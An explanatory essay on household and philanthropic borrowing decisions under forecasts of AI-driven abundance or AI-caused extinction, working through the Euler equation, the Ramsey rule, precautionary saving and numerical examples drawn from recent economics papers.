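# Why AI abundance and AI doom both appear to recommend borrowing now

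## What makes borrowing from the future worthwhile?

Someone who takes out a loan spends more today and gives up whatever the repayment would have bought later. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the interest and on how badly the borrower will miss the money at repayment. For most people, the answer depends on ordinary things such as a raise, a pension or a layoff. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added two stranger possible futures, one in which people become many times richer and one in which AI kills everybody. Several economists have noticed that both seem to favour spending sooner. The standard theory of saving offers a way to judge that claim.

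### Saving less and borrowing more

Saving moves spending in the opposite direction, from the present to the future. Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and normally saves $5,000 of it at a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of 2 percent. This year it wants to spend another $1,000. It can save only $4,000 and have $1,020 less next year, or it can save the usual $5,000, borrow $1,000 at the same 2 percent, and owe $1,020 next year. Either way, it spends the same amount in each year.

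This is why, in an essay on AI and interest rates for the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can treat "save less or even borrow" as one piece of advice. In practice, lenders charge households more interest than banks pay them on savings, so spending savings is usually cheaper than borrowing. A person with substantial savings could act on the whole argument without taking out a loan.

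### Who borrows, and for what

When a household borrows, the people who benefit from the money are mostly the same people who repay it, though heirs may bear some of the cost.

A philanthropist spends money to help other people, so a borrowed dollar is worth whatever good it does them. Chow and colleagues suggest that a donor who expects advanced AI sooner than market prices imply might borrow now to fund AI safety research. They call this "impatient philanthropy", a play on the economist Philip Trammell's "patient philanthropy", in which a donor who cares equally about all generations lets a fund grow for a very long time before spending it.

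A government borrows on behalf of its citizens, and some of the taxpayers who will repay the debt are still children or not yet born. The government therefore has to compare different people's wellbeing, as well as compare this year with a later one.

The use of the money matters as much as the borrower. Borrowing to consume raises spending now and lowers it later, while borrowing to invest leaves today's consumption unchanged and can raise future income. For example, a shopkeeper who borrows $1,000 at 5 percent and buys equipment that returns 8 percent is $30 better off next year, without having to reduce later consumption. Economic models treat the two decisions separately. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing economies, uses one condition for household debt and another for physical capital. The gain from investing in capital includes the rent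 it will earn, the capital left after depreciation, and a saving on the cost of adjusting the capital stock later.

The possibility of extinction sharpens the difference between borrowing to invest and borrowing to consume. If humanity ends, the shopkeeper's debt disappears, but so does the income from the equipment. The loan is therefore worthwhile only if it pays off in the futures where people survive, however likely extinction is. A higher chance of extinction strengthens the case for borrowing to pay for a holiday, because the borrower will already have had the holiday if the debt disappears. Spending that lowers the chance of extinction doesn't fit either category and needs separate treatment.

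### Marginal utility and curvature

An extra $100 means a great deal to someone who is short of rent and very little to a millionaire. Economists call the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and they nearly always assume that it falls as consumption rises. How fast it falls is the curvature, for which they write the Greek letter η (eta). The usual formula is

u'(c) = c^(−η)

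where c is consumption and u'(c) is marginal utility. If today's consumption counts as 1, the formula gives these values for one more dollar:

| Consumption compared with today | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Ten times | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With η = 2, a household that becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar a hundredth as much as it does now. Marginal utility can fall no lower than zero as a household gets richer, but it can rise without limit as the household gets poorer. This asymmetry is the reason for precautionary saving, the money people put aside in case their income turns out low.

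Nobody can observe η directly, so Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, inferred it from behaviour in four ways, including from the design of income tax and the amount of risk people pay insurers to cover. Their central estimate was 1.5, and their confidence interval excluded 1, the figure in official British guidance at the time. Acland and Greenberg point out in *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting* that governments need η to decide how much more a dollar counts when it goes to a poor person and how heavily to discount benefits that arrive later.

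Researchers studying AI and interest rates have not settled on a value. Chow and colleagues use 1, whereas *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses 2 to translate movements in bond yields into changes in expected growth. The choice makes a modest difference if consumption doubles (0.5 against 0.25), but a tenfold difference if consumption rises tenfold. The figures at that end of the table are a long extrapolation, since no data from tax schedules or insurance markets show how a whole population behaves after becoming ten times richer.

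### The borrowing rule

Borrowing one more dollar lets the borrower consume an extra dollar today, which is worth u'(c₀), where c₀ is consumption today. Later the borrower gives up R dollars, where R is the gross interest rate, or the total owed per dollar borrowed, after inflation. For a ten-year loan at a real rate of 2 percent, R is 1.22.

How much it hurts to give up those R dollars depends on which future arrives. Let s stand for one possible future, p(s) for its probability and c(s) for the borrower's consumption in it. The expected pain of repaying is R times the marginal utility in each future, weighted by that future's probability and added up. Borrowing the extra dollar is worthwhile if

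u'(c₀) > R × Σ p(s) u'(c(s))

A future in which humanity is extinct adds zero to the sum. Its probability still affects the sum, because the more likely extinction is, the less probability remains for futures in which somebody has to repay.

An example without AI shows when borrowing is worthwhile. A household consumes $40,000 this year. Next year it has an even chance of a promotion that would raise its consumption to $50,000, and otherwise it will consume $40,000 again. With η = 2 and today's marginal utility set to 1, an extra dollar next year will be worth 1 without the promotion and 0.64 with it, or 0.82 on average. Since 1/0.82 is about 1.22, the household gains from borrowing a first dollar at any real interest rate below about 22 percent. That 22 percent is its break-even interest rate, the rate at which it gains nothing by borrowing or saving one more dollar.

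The household should borrow only about $1,200, even though the bank's 8 percent rate looks like a bargain. Each dollar it borrows makes it a little richer today and a little poorer next year, so the two sides of the inequality soon become equal. The rule applies only to the next dollar, so when the break-even rate is far above the market rate, the household should borrow something, but the right amount may be very small.

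Chow and colleagues give an example involving extinction. Someone expects a 50 percent chance that humanity will be gone next year, and otherwise the same income as now. At a real interest rate of zero, a $10 loan costs this person $5 in expectation, because there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. The break-even rate is 100 percent, since a 50 percent chance of owing $20 is an expected repayment of $10. The rule gives the same answer because the sum on the right is 0.5, so R must be 2 for the two sides to be equal.

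Economists call the version with an equals sign the Euler equation. Finance has its own form, in which an asset's price is the sum of its payoffs in each possible future, weighted by how much investors value money in that future. Andrews and Farboodi set that weight to zero after extinction because they presume investors place no value on payouts that nobody is alive to receive. They add that the weight could also fall to zero in a world where everyone can consume without limit, though under the formula above it gets very close to zero but never reaches it. They treat disasters with survivors differently, because assets keep paying while people are poor, and a safe dollar becomes more valuable than before.

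One person's death also differs from extinction. A parent who dies in debt leaves a smaller estate, and a parent who cares about the children will count that as a cost today. Extinction leaves no heirs, so the zero is easier to defend for the end of humanity than for a borrower's own death. However, most of the evidence on how people save in the face of death comes from individual mortality.

The rule as written counts wellbeing equally whenever it occurs, but many people count later wellbeing for less merely because it is later. The rate at which they do so is called pure time preference, written ρ (rho), and it divides the right-hand side of the rule by 1 + ρ for every year of the loan. Chow and colleagues set it at 1 percent a year. An impatient person will therefore borrow somewhat more than the rule implies, whatever they believe about AI.

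### Abundance, doom and the futures in between

Applying the rule to AI requires a list of possible futures, which can be sorted into three groups. In AI abundance, AI makes average consumption many times higher than it is today. In AI doom, AI causes human extinction. Middle scenarios are all the futures in which people are alive but not vastly richer, including ordinary growth, stagnation, mass job loss, and disasters that leave survivors.

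*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sorts similar outcomes by four yes-or-no questions. The first is whether an AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The second is whether it takes over the main decisions in society. The third is whether the goals of an AI that takes over conflict with human flourishing, and the fourth is whether goals that start out good fail to adjust when circumstances change. Doom follows from a yes to the third or fourth question. Abundance, which the paper calls "cornucopia", requires a takeover by an AI whose goals are good and stay good. If the AI never arrives, the result is "more of the same". If it arrives and people stay in charge, growth is faster but does not explode. The paper also counts as doom futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Under the borrowing rule,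 those futures belong with the middle scenarios, because survivors can still be poor and may still owe money.

Growiec and Prettner illustrate the tree with made-up probabilities. Setting all four junctions at one half gives a 19 percent chance of doom, a 6 percent chance of cornucopia, and a 75 percent chance of something in between. If the AI is certain to arrive and 80 percent likely to take over, with a 10 percent chance of going wrong at each of the last two junctions, the chance of doom is 15 percent and the chance of cornucopia is 65 percent. The two forecasts give similar chances of doom but very different chances of the other outcomes, so a probability of doom is only part of what a borrower needs to apply the rule.

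In both illustrations, abundance and doom are on the same branch, the one where the takeover happens. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a model of why investors might pay high prices for AI stocks, also links the two, following the economist Charles Jones's reasoning that an AI strong enough to produce enormous growth is also the kind most likely to end humanity. News of faster progress can therefore make both extremes more likely and the outcomes in between less likely.

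Which label fits also depends on when the debt falls due. Consumption rises tenfold in about nine years at 30 percent annual growth, in 16 to 17 years at 15 percent, and in more than 50 years at 4.5 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme" case in which US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Total output that year is still only 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations, such as management and office jobs, is unemployed. Even in this case, a loan due in 2030 would fall due in a middle scenario, though a 20-year mortgage might not if growth stayed at 15 percent.

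Both AI abundance and AI doom have serious backers in late 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) describes this forecast as common among AI insiders. Leading AI pioneers have backed Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano's warning of possible human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In one survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

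Many informed people expect neither abundance nor doom, at least for a while. Moll and Imas, both economists, are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they still think 4 to 5 percent growth is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That would roughly double the economy over 15 years. Estimates of the chance of extinction vary more. Those that Growiec and Prettner collect run from below 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 percent of each group it asked expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

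## Why do expected riches and expected extinction give the same advice?

Abundance and extinction both reduce the expected pain of repaying a loan, because a rich borrower barely misses the money and after extinction nobody is left to pay. Chow and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 post and turned it into an academic paper later that year. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, credits Charles Jones with the broader point that beliefs about AI should change people's decisions.

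In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says his work on AI and interest rates grew out of debates with friends in San Francisco who expected AI to soon bring enormous prosperity or kill everyone. He focused on interest rates because expecting either outcome would push them up. Stock prices are harder to interpret, since extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might raise their value.

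### From the borrowing rule to an interest rate

The break-even interest rate puts a number on the argument. Take a one-year loan at a real interest rate r, so that the borrower owes 1 + r for every dollar. At the break-even rate, with pure time preference included, the two sides of the borrowing rule are equal:

u'(c₀) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × Σ p(s) u'(c(s))

Now suppose that only two things can happen. With probability δ, the extinction hazard, humanity ends during the year. With probability 1 − δ, people survive and their consumption grows at the rate g, from c₀ to c₀(1 + g). Extinction adds zero to the sum, so only the second future counts. Writing marginal utility as c^(−η) gives

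c₀^(−η) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × (1 − δ) × c₀^(−η) × (1 + g)^(−η)

Today's consumption appears on both sides and cancels out. Rearranging what remains gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η / (1 − δ)

For small percentages, multiplying factors like these is almost the same as adding the percentages (the logarithm of 1 + x is close to x). The result is

r = ρ + δ + ηg

If pure time preference is 1 percent, the extinction hazard 0.5 percent, growth 2 percent and η = 1.5, the break-even rate is about 1 + 0.5 + (1.5 × 2) = 4.5 percent. The exact formula gives 4.6 percent.

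Growth and extinction hazard both enter the formula with a plus sign, so a person who raises either forecast should be willing to pay more interest. One percentage point of hazard has the same effect as 1/η points of growth. With η = 2 that is half a point, which is why Andrews and Farboodi can explain the same average fall in bond yields by either a 0.049-point drop in annual growth or a 0.098-point drop in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

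Economists call the formula the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, and usually write it with two terms. Chow and colleagues also use two terms, counting the risk of extinction as part of time discounting. Keeping δ separate is clearer here because ρ reflects how much someone cares about the future, while δ is a forecast of whether there will be one.

The simple sum fails when the yearly risk is large. In the earlier example of a 50 percent chance of extinction next year, with no growth and no time preference, the sum gives a break-even interest rate of 50 percent. The exact formula gives a gross return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is the 100 percent interest rate that Chow and colleagues report.

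The derivation also assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow if they survive. When they don't, their wish to save as a precaution lowers the break-even rate. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a formula for normally distributed growth that subtracts half of η² times the variance of growth. With η = 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 percentage points. News about AI that raises expected growth can therefore lower the break-even rate if it makes growth uncertain enough.

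### How much AI raises the break-even rate

The best-known example in the 2023 post assumes growth of 30 percent a year, the researcher Tom Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth". Chow and colleagues use 1 percent for pure time preference and 1 for η. With those values, raising growth from 2 percent to 30 percent raises the real interest rate from 3 percent to 31 percent. A higher η makes the increase larger. At 1.5, the value Groom and Maddison estimated for Britain, the rate rises from 4 percent to about 50 percent under the exact formula.

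That example assumes everyone is certain of explosive growth. For a more realistic figure, Chow and colleagues built a model in which "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive. The yearly chance is 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052, based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Until the AI arrives, the economy grows at 1.8 percent a year. When it arrives, it has a 15 percent chance of being misaligned, with goals that conflict with human values, in which case humanity ends. Otherwise it is aligned and growth jumps to 30 percent a year.

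Without any prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8 percent, which is simply 1 percent for time preference plus 1.8 percent for growth. With the AI forecast included, the rate is 5.9 percent. The result depends heavily on how soon AI arrives:

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year rate (percentage points) | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8% |
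| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 (the main case) | about 3 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 15.8% |

These figures date from the start of 2023, so the last two rows describe people who gave AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years or within five.

In the table, the rise in the rate is close to the average yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. An even chance of arrival within five years works out to about 13 percent a year, and the rate rises by 13 points. An even chance within ten years is about 6.7 percent a year, and the rate rises by 6.5 points. The chance of AI arriving therefore raises the rate much as a risk of extinction would, even when the AI will probably be good for people.

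Expected riches and expected extinction give the same advice because the loan is long. After ten years of 30 percent growth, consumption is nearly 14 times higher, and with η = 1 an extra dollar is worth only 7 percent of what it is worth today. After extinction it is worth nothing. For a 30-year loan, the difference between 7 percent and nothing hardly affects the calculation.

It therefore makes little difference in this model whether the AI is aligned. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100 percent, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The second figure follows from their yearly chances of transformative AI, which leave a probability of about 37 percent that none arrives by 2052. If every arrival means extinction, somebody repays the loan only in those futures. A 37 percent chance of surviving 30 years is equivalent to an extinction risk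 of about 3.3 percent a year. Adding 1 percent for time preference and 1.8 percent for growth gives 6.1 percent, and the exact formula gives 6.3.

For a short loan, however, alignment matters a lot. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within the year, with the same assumptions about preferences and growth. The break-even rate on a one-year loan rises from 2.8 percent to 5.1 percent if the AI is sure to be aligned, and to 14.2 percent if it is sure to be misaligned. The rise is smaller with aligned AI because a dollar after one year of explosive growth is still worth 77 percent of what it is worth today.

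The model also leaves out most middle scenarios. Its only outcomes are ordinary growth, 30 percent growth and extinction, though a separate test adds stagnation. If AI instead raised growth to 5 percent, the upper end of the range Moll and Imas consider reasonable, consumption would be about 1.6 times higher after ten years. An extra dollar would still be worth 61 percent of its value today, so abundance and extinction would no longer have similar effects on the decision to borrow.

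The 2026 version of the paper keeps the main conclusion of the first. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, summarise its argument that either rapid growth or an existential threat would raise long-term real interest rates. Both work through consumption smoothing, people's preference for a steady standard of living over plenty in one period and hardship in another.

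### When a future payment is worth nothing

At both extremes, a payment might be worth exactly nothing, either because humanity is extinct or because everyone in a "post-scarcity" society can consume without limit. Andrews and Farboodi ask what asset prices can still reveal if that is possible.

Finance theory normally assumes that investors place some value on money in every possible future. If they placed none on money in a particular future, an asset that paid only in that future would be free, and economists assume that traders would buy it until its price rose above zero. Andrews and Farboodi allow the value to be zero because nobody would bother to buy a payout that is useless in the only future where it arrives.

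Let q be the probability that a payment on some future date will be worth nothing, and let M be the weight investors put on money in each future. The price today of an asset that pays Y on that date is

V(Y) = (1 − q) × E[M × Y, given that M is above zero]

where E means the average across possible futures. The factor 1 − q is the same for every asset that pays on that date. Dividing one asset's price by another's makes it cancel, so the ratio depends only on the remaining futures, the ones in which money still has some value.

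Consider two government bonds due in 20 years, one paying a fixed sum and the other a sum that rises with inflation. Suppose they would cost $55 and $65 if neither extreme could happen. A 20 percent chance that one of the extremes arrives before the bonds are due lowers the prices to $44 and $52. The lower prices mean that both bonds pay a higher interest rate, but the first still costs 85 percent as much as the second. If that ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about the futures in which neither extreme happens, for example about inflation. The prices don't show whether investors were worried about extinction or looking forward to unlimited wealth.

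The same factor applies to a borrower. Suppose someone would break even on a 20-year loan at 3 percent a year if neither extreme were possible. A 40 percent chance that repayment will cost nothing raises the break-even rate to about 5.7 percent. This rate is the same whether the 40 percent is all extinction, all post-scarcity or half of each. But the 3 percent still depends on what the borrower expects to earn and spend in the other 60 percent of futures.

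### Easy repayment and no repayment

In a rich future, the borrower repays the debt in full, but if humanity is extinct, nobody repays anything.

Two people can have the same break-even rate, one because she expects riches and the other because he expects extinction, and still need to borrow different amounts. Suppose both consume $40,000 this year and can borrow at a real rate of zero, with η = 1 and no pure time preference. The optimist is certain that she can consume $80,000 next year. The pessimist expects a 50 percent chance of extinction, and to consume another $40,000 if he survives. Each has a break-even rate of 100 percent on the first dollar borrowed.

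The optimist should borrow $20,000 and consume $60,000 in both years. The pessimist should borrow only about $13,300, which allows $53,300 this year but leaves $26,700 next year if humanity survives. Borrowing more would make that second year too lean to justify the extra consumption now. If their forecasts are right, the optimist never consumes less than today's $40,000, while the pessimist has an even chance of consuming a third less than that next year.

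The abundance argument for borrowing, unlike the extinction argument, assumes that marginal utility falls as people get richer. If η were zero, a dollar would mean as much to a millionaire as to anyone else, and growth would give no reason to borrow. The extinction term does not contain η, so it would stay the same.

Chow and colleagues examine several kinds of economic model to see how general the argument is. One treats the whole population as a single typical household. Others include overlapping generations, or people who face their own income risks and cannot borrow freely. A higher chance of extinction raises the interest rate in all of them, and so does faster growth as long as it lowers marginal utility.

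They also describe two cases in which growth would not do that. In one, people care only about how their consumption compares with the average. If AI made everyone ten times richer, nobody would get ahead, and giving up a dollar (adjusted for the new average) would hurt as much as before. The other case comes from Philip Trammell's work on new products. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, for example, even very rich people might have urgent uses for another dollar. In both cases, expected abundance would give no reason to borrow, but expected extinction still would.

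Few people care only about their relative position, so the first case is best read as an extreme. The second case is harder to dismiss, because forecasts of abundance often include medical advances and other things that money cannot buy today. A person who expects to want those things badly and have to pay for them should put less weight on the riches argument than the table of interest rates implies.

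### The rate on offer

For one borrower, the formula r = ρ + δ + ηg gives the break-even interest rate that follows from that person's forecasts. If everyone holds the same forecasts, they all want to borrow and nobody wants to lend, so the market rate has to rise until it reaches that break-even rate. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin compares savings to apples, whose price goes up when fewer are for sale.

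Expecting abundance or doom therefore makes borrowing worthwhile only if lenders don't share that expectation and it proves correct. If everybody expects 30 percent growth and lenders charge 31 percent, an optimist with the preferences in the first example gains nothing from a loan. The same optimist would gain from borrowing at 3 percent if lenders expected growth of 2 percent. Chow and colleagues limit their advice to save less or borrow to people whose own discount rate is above the market interest rate.

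Borrowing does have an advantage over other ways of acting on that disagreement. Someone who bets that interest rates will rise benefits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the gains. A borrower who fears extinction can spend the money right away, whether or not other investors ever agree.

Someone whose forecasts match the main case in the table has a break-even rate of 5.9 percent on a 30-year loan. For them, the first dollar is worth borrowing at a real rate of 4 percent but not at 7 percent, even though their view of AI is the same in both cases. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays it all after 30 years owes about $3,200 at 4 percent, $5,600 at 5.9 percent and $7,600 at 7 percent.

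The 5.9 percent is probably too high to be anyone's actual break-even rate. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model still gives 2.8 percent, while the real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues accept that their simple model overstates the level, and put more trust in the three-point rise that AI adds. If a household's break-even rate without AI equals the government's rate, the prospect of AI makes borrowing worthwhile only when a lender charges less than three points above that rate.

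Spending savings avoids that extra charge. If a household's break-even rate is 5 percent, its savings earn 2 percent and its bank lends at 7 percent, it should spend some of its savings and not borrow.

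## Which possible futures decide how much to borrow?

In the model Chow and colleagues used to get their 5.9 percent interest rate, nobody ever becomes poorer. Real households sometimes do, and debt hurts them most when that happens. Including such futures in the borrowing rule lowers the highest interest rate worth paying, and can mean that no loan is worth taking.

### A household with four possible futures

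Suppose a household has an income of 100 now and no savings. It must repay any loan in a later period of the same length, out of its income then. Curvature is 2, and there is no pure time preference. The household expects a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 20 percent chance that its income will be ten times higher, and a 70 percent chance that its income will not change.

If one more unit of consumption today is worth 1, a unit later is worth 0 after extinction, 0.01 if the household is rich, and 1 if its income is unchanged. The average is

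(0.10 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.01) + (0.70 × 1) = 0.702

Since 1/0.702 is about 1.42, the household breaks even at an interest rate of 42 percent over the whole period. If repayment is ten years away, that works out to 3.6 percent a year.

Nearly all of the 0.702 comes from the future in which nothing changes. If the rich future made the household a hundred times richer instead of ten, the average would fall only to 0.70002. How much to borrow therefore depends on how likely the household is to miss out on an AI boom, and hardly at all on how big the boom would be.

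The household might also end up worse off than today. If a couple earns two similar salaries and loses one to AI, for example, their income falls by about half. A household can fall behind even while the economy booms. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes an abstract describing a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

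With η = 2, a household on half its present income values another unit four times as much as it does now. Moving 10 points of probability from unchanged income to halved income gives this result:

| Future | Probability | Value of one more unit | Probability × value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tenfold income | 20% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Unchanged income | 60% | 1 | 0.600 | 59.9% |
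| Halved income | 10% | 4 | 0.400 | 39.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.002 | 100% |

The total is now slightly above 1, so the household should turn down even an interest-free loan, although it still sees a 30 percent chance of riches or extinction.

The last column shows how much weight each future gets in the decision. A 10 percent chance of halved income gets 40 percent of the weight, while the 30 percent chance of an AI extreme gets almost none. Finance theorists call these weights risk-neutral probabilities.

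Moving one percentage point of probability from unchanged income to extinction lowers the total by 0.01. Moving one point from unchanged income to halved income raises it by 0.03, so three points of extinction cancel one point of halved income. It takes 15 points of extinction to cancel one point of a three-quarters fall in income, and about one to cancel one point of a 30 percent fall.

### Why the best loan is small

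The 42 percent break-even rate in the example without a fall in income makes borrowing look very attractive. At zero interest, though, the best loan is only about 9. It solves

(100 + b)^(−2) = 0.7 × (100 − b)^(−2) + 0.2 × (1000 − b)^(−2)

where b is the amount borrowed. With b = 9, the household consumes 109 now and 91 later if its income has not changed, and that gap is enough to use up the whole advantage of borrowing.

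The benefit is small too. The first unit borrowed is worth about 0.3 units of present income after subtracting the expected burden of repaying it, and each further unit is worth less. The interest-free loan of 9 benefits the household as much as a gift of 1.3 today. A real interest rate of 3 percent a year for ten years cuts the best loan to about 1.2, even though that rate is below the break-even rate of 3.6 percent.

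If the household is certain that its income will rise from 100 to 1,000, it should borrow 450 at zero interest and consume 550 in both periods. If there is a 10 percent chance that its income stays at 100, it should borrow only about 52. Even a 1 percent chance reduces the best loan to about 81.

The household could not repay a loan of more than 100 if its income stayed at 100. As the loan approaches that size, consumption in the unchanged future approaches zero, and the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit. The best loan under this formula is therefore always smaller than the lowest income the household might have to repay it from, however unlikely that income is. In practice the limit is less strict, because bankruptcy courts can release people from debts they cannot pay.

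Because the rich future hardly affects the decision, there is a shortcut for examples in which income never falls. If p is the probability of unchanged income, the best interest-free loan with η = 2 is close to

b = 100 × (1 − √p) / (1 + √p)

Someone who thinks riches and extinction together have a 10 percent chance should borrow about 3. At 50 percent, the best loan is about 17. How that chance is split between riches and extinction barely matters, because both forecasts favor borrowing. But the best loan stays modest until the middle scenarios become quite unlikely.

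A household that borrows cautiously gives up less than it might seem from these numbers. If the tenfold income does arrive, a household that borrowed 52 instead of 450 still gets nearly half of the possible benefit, because the first units borrowed are the most useful. If income does not change, a household that borrowed 450 would owe more than four times what it earns in the whole period.

### When borrowing still makes sense

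People who think extinction or great riches are more likely can justify much larger loans. With a 40 percent chance of extinction, a 40 percent chance of tenfold riches and a 20 percent chance of unchanged income, one unit later is worth an average of 0.204 units now. The break-even interest rate is therefore 390 percent over the period, or about 17 percent a year if repayment is ten years away. The best loan is about 38 at zero interest and about 26 at 3 percent a year.

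Possible falls in income shrink this loan but don't eliminate it. If 10 of the remaining 20 percentage points are a chance that income halves, the best interest-free loan drops from 38 to about 11. If all 20 are, the best loan is about 4, so someone who holds these beliefs should still borrow something interest-free.

How much to borrow also depends on curvature. The next table varies η for the original household, which has a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 20 percent chance of riches. In the last two columns, 10 points of probability are moved from unchanged income to halved income.

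| Curvature (η) | Later value, no fall in income | Best loan | Later value, 10% chance of halved income | Best loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 16 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 12 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 6 | 1.40 | none (save 4) |

With η = 1, the household should still borrow at any rate below about 22 percent over the period, despite the chance of losing half its income. With η = 1.5, the value Groom and Maddison estimated for Britain, borrowing is barely worthwhile. With η = 3, the household should save.

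If income cannot fall, η hardly changes the later value of money, which stays between 0.70 and 0.72. If income can fall, the value ranges from 0.82 to 1.40, depending on η. Two people with identical forecasts about AI can therefore disagree about whether to borrow at all, only because one of them minds poverty more.

### Precautionary saving

Economists have studied this reason to save since the 1960s. Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that people who dislike risk will save more when the future is uncertain only if the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster and faster as consumption falls. In mathematical terms, marginal utility must be convex, meaning that the third derivative of the utility function is positive.

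If an even chance of 50 or 150 replaces a guaranteed future income of 100, the average income stays the same. But with η = 2, an extra unit of income worth 1 at an income of 100 is worth 4 at 50 and 0.44 at 150. Its average value therefore rises from 1 to 2.22, which is a strong reason to save.

Now suppose the value a person gets from an extra unit falls in a straight line, from 1.5 at an income of 50 to 0.5 at 150. This person would pay to avoid the gamble, because a loss of 50 hurts more than a gain of 50 helps. But the average value of an extra unit is still 1, so the gamble gives them no reason to save more.

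Kimball (1990), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, measured the strength of the motive the way economists already measured dislike of risk. Kimball's measure, called prudence, is −u'''/u'', where the primes count derivatives. Under the formula c^(−η) for marginal utility, prudence equals (η + 1)/c. For small risks, half of prudence times the variance of income gives the certain pay cut that would make someone save as much as the risk does.

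With η = 2 and an even chance of earning 80 or 120, that pay cut is about 6. The same person would pay only about 4 to insure fully against the risk. People with these preferences therefore save more than their willingness to pay for insurance would suggest.

A forecast of average growth is a poor guide to borrowing. Suppose a household has an even chance of earning ten times its present income or half of it. Its expected income is more than five times what it earns now. Yet with η = 2, an extra unit of income later is worth, on average, 2.005 times as much as one today, so at zero interest the household should save about 12 percent of its present income.

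Sandmo (1970) separated uncertainty about income from uncertainty about the return on savings. Under the usual assumptions, an uncertain income encourages saving. An uncertain return may make people want a bigger cushion, but it also makes each unit they save less dependable. AI could create both kinds of uncertainty. A worker who fears losing a job to AI has a reason to save, but that reason is weaker if the savings are in shares that could collapse at the same time.

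### A disaster that leaves survivors

With η = 2, the possibility of a survivable disaster is usually a reason not to borrow, even though the possibility of extinction is a reason to borrow.

Suppose a household faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance that its income stays the same. If the catastrophe kills everybody, the average value of a unit of income later, relative to one today, is 0.9, and the household gains from borrowing at any rate below 11 percent. If everybody survives on half their income, each unit is worth four times as much to them, and the average is 0.9 + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3. The break-even rate is then about minus 23 percent, so the household would be willing to save even if it got back only 77 for every 100 it put away. If survivors have a quarter of their former income, the average is 2.5.

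Andrews and Farboodi, like Chow and colleagues, note that the risk of a survivable disaster can lower real interest rates for the same reason.

Many disasters would kill some people and impoverish the rest. If death cancels the debt and survivors live on half their income, the possibility of disaster is a reason to save as long as the household has more than a 25 percent chance of surviving it. Survivors would value money four times as much as they do today, so at a 25 percent chance of survival, the expected value of money after the disaster equals its value now. A disaster could also destroy banks and their records, which might wipe out savings and debts, so the 25 percent threshold applies to the chance that both the household and its savings or debts survive.

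Published estimates of "doom" often combine extinction with futures that have survivors. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Chow and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment may leave people alive but poor and in debt.

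A borrower who treats the whole 10 percent as extinction could borrow far too much. In the original example, suppose that 5 of the 10 percentage points are extinction and the other 5 leave the household alive on half its income. The later value of a unit then rises from 0.702 to 0.902, the break-even rate falls from 42 percent to 11 percent, and the best interest-free loan falls from about 9 to about 2.

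### Seven percent growth and a small rise in interest rates

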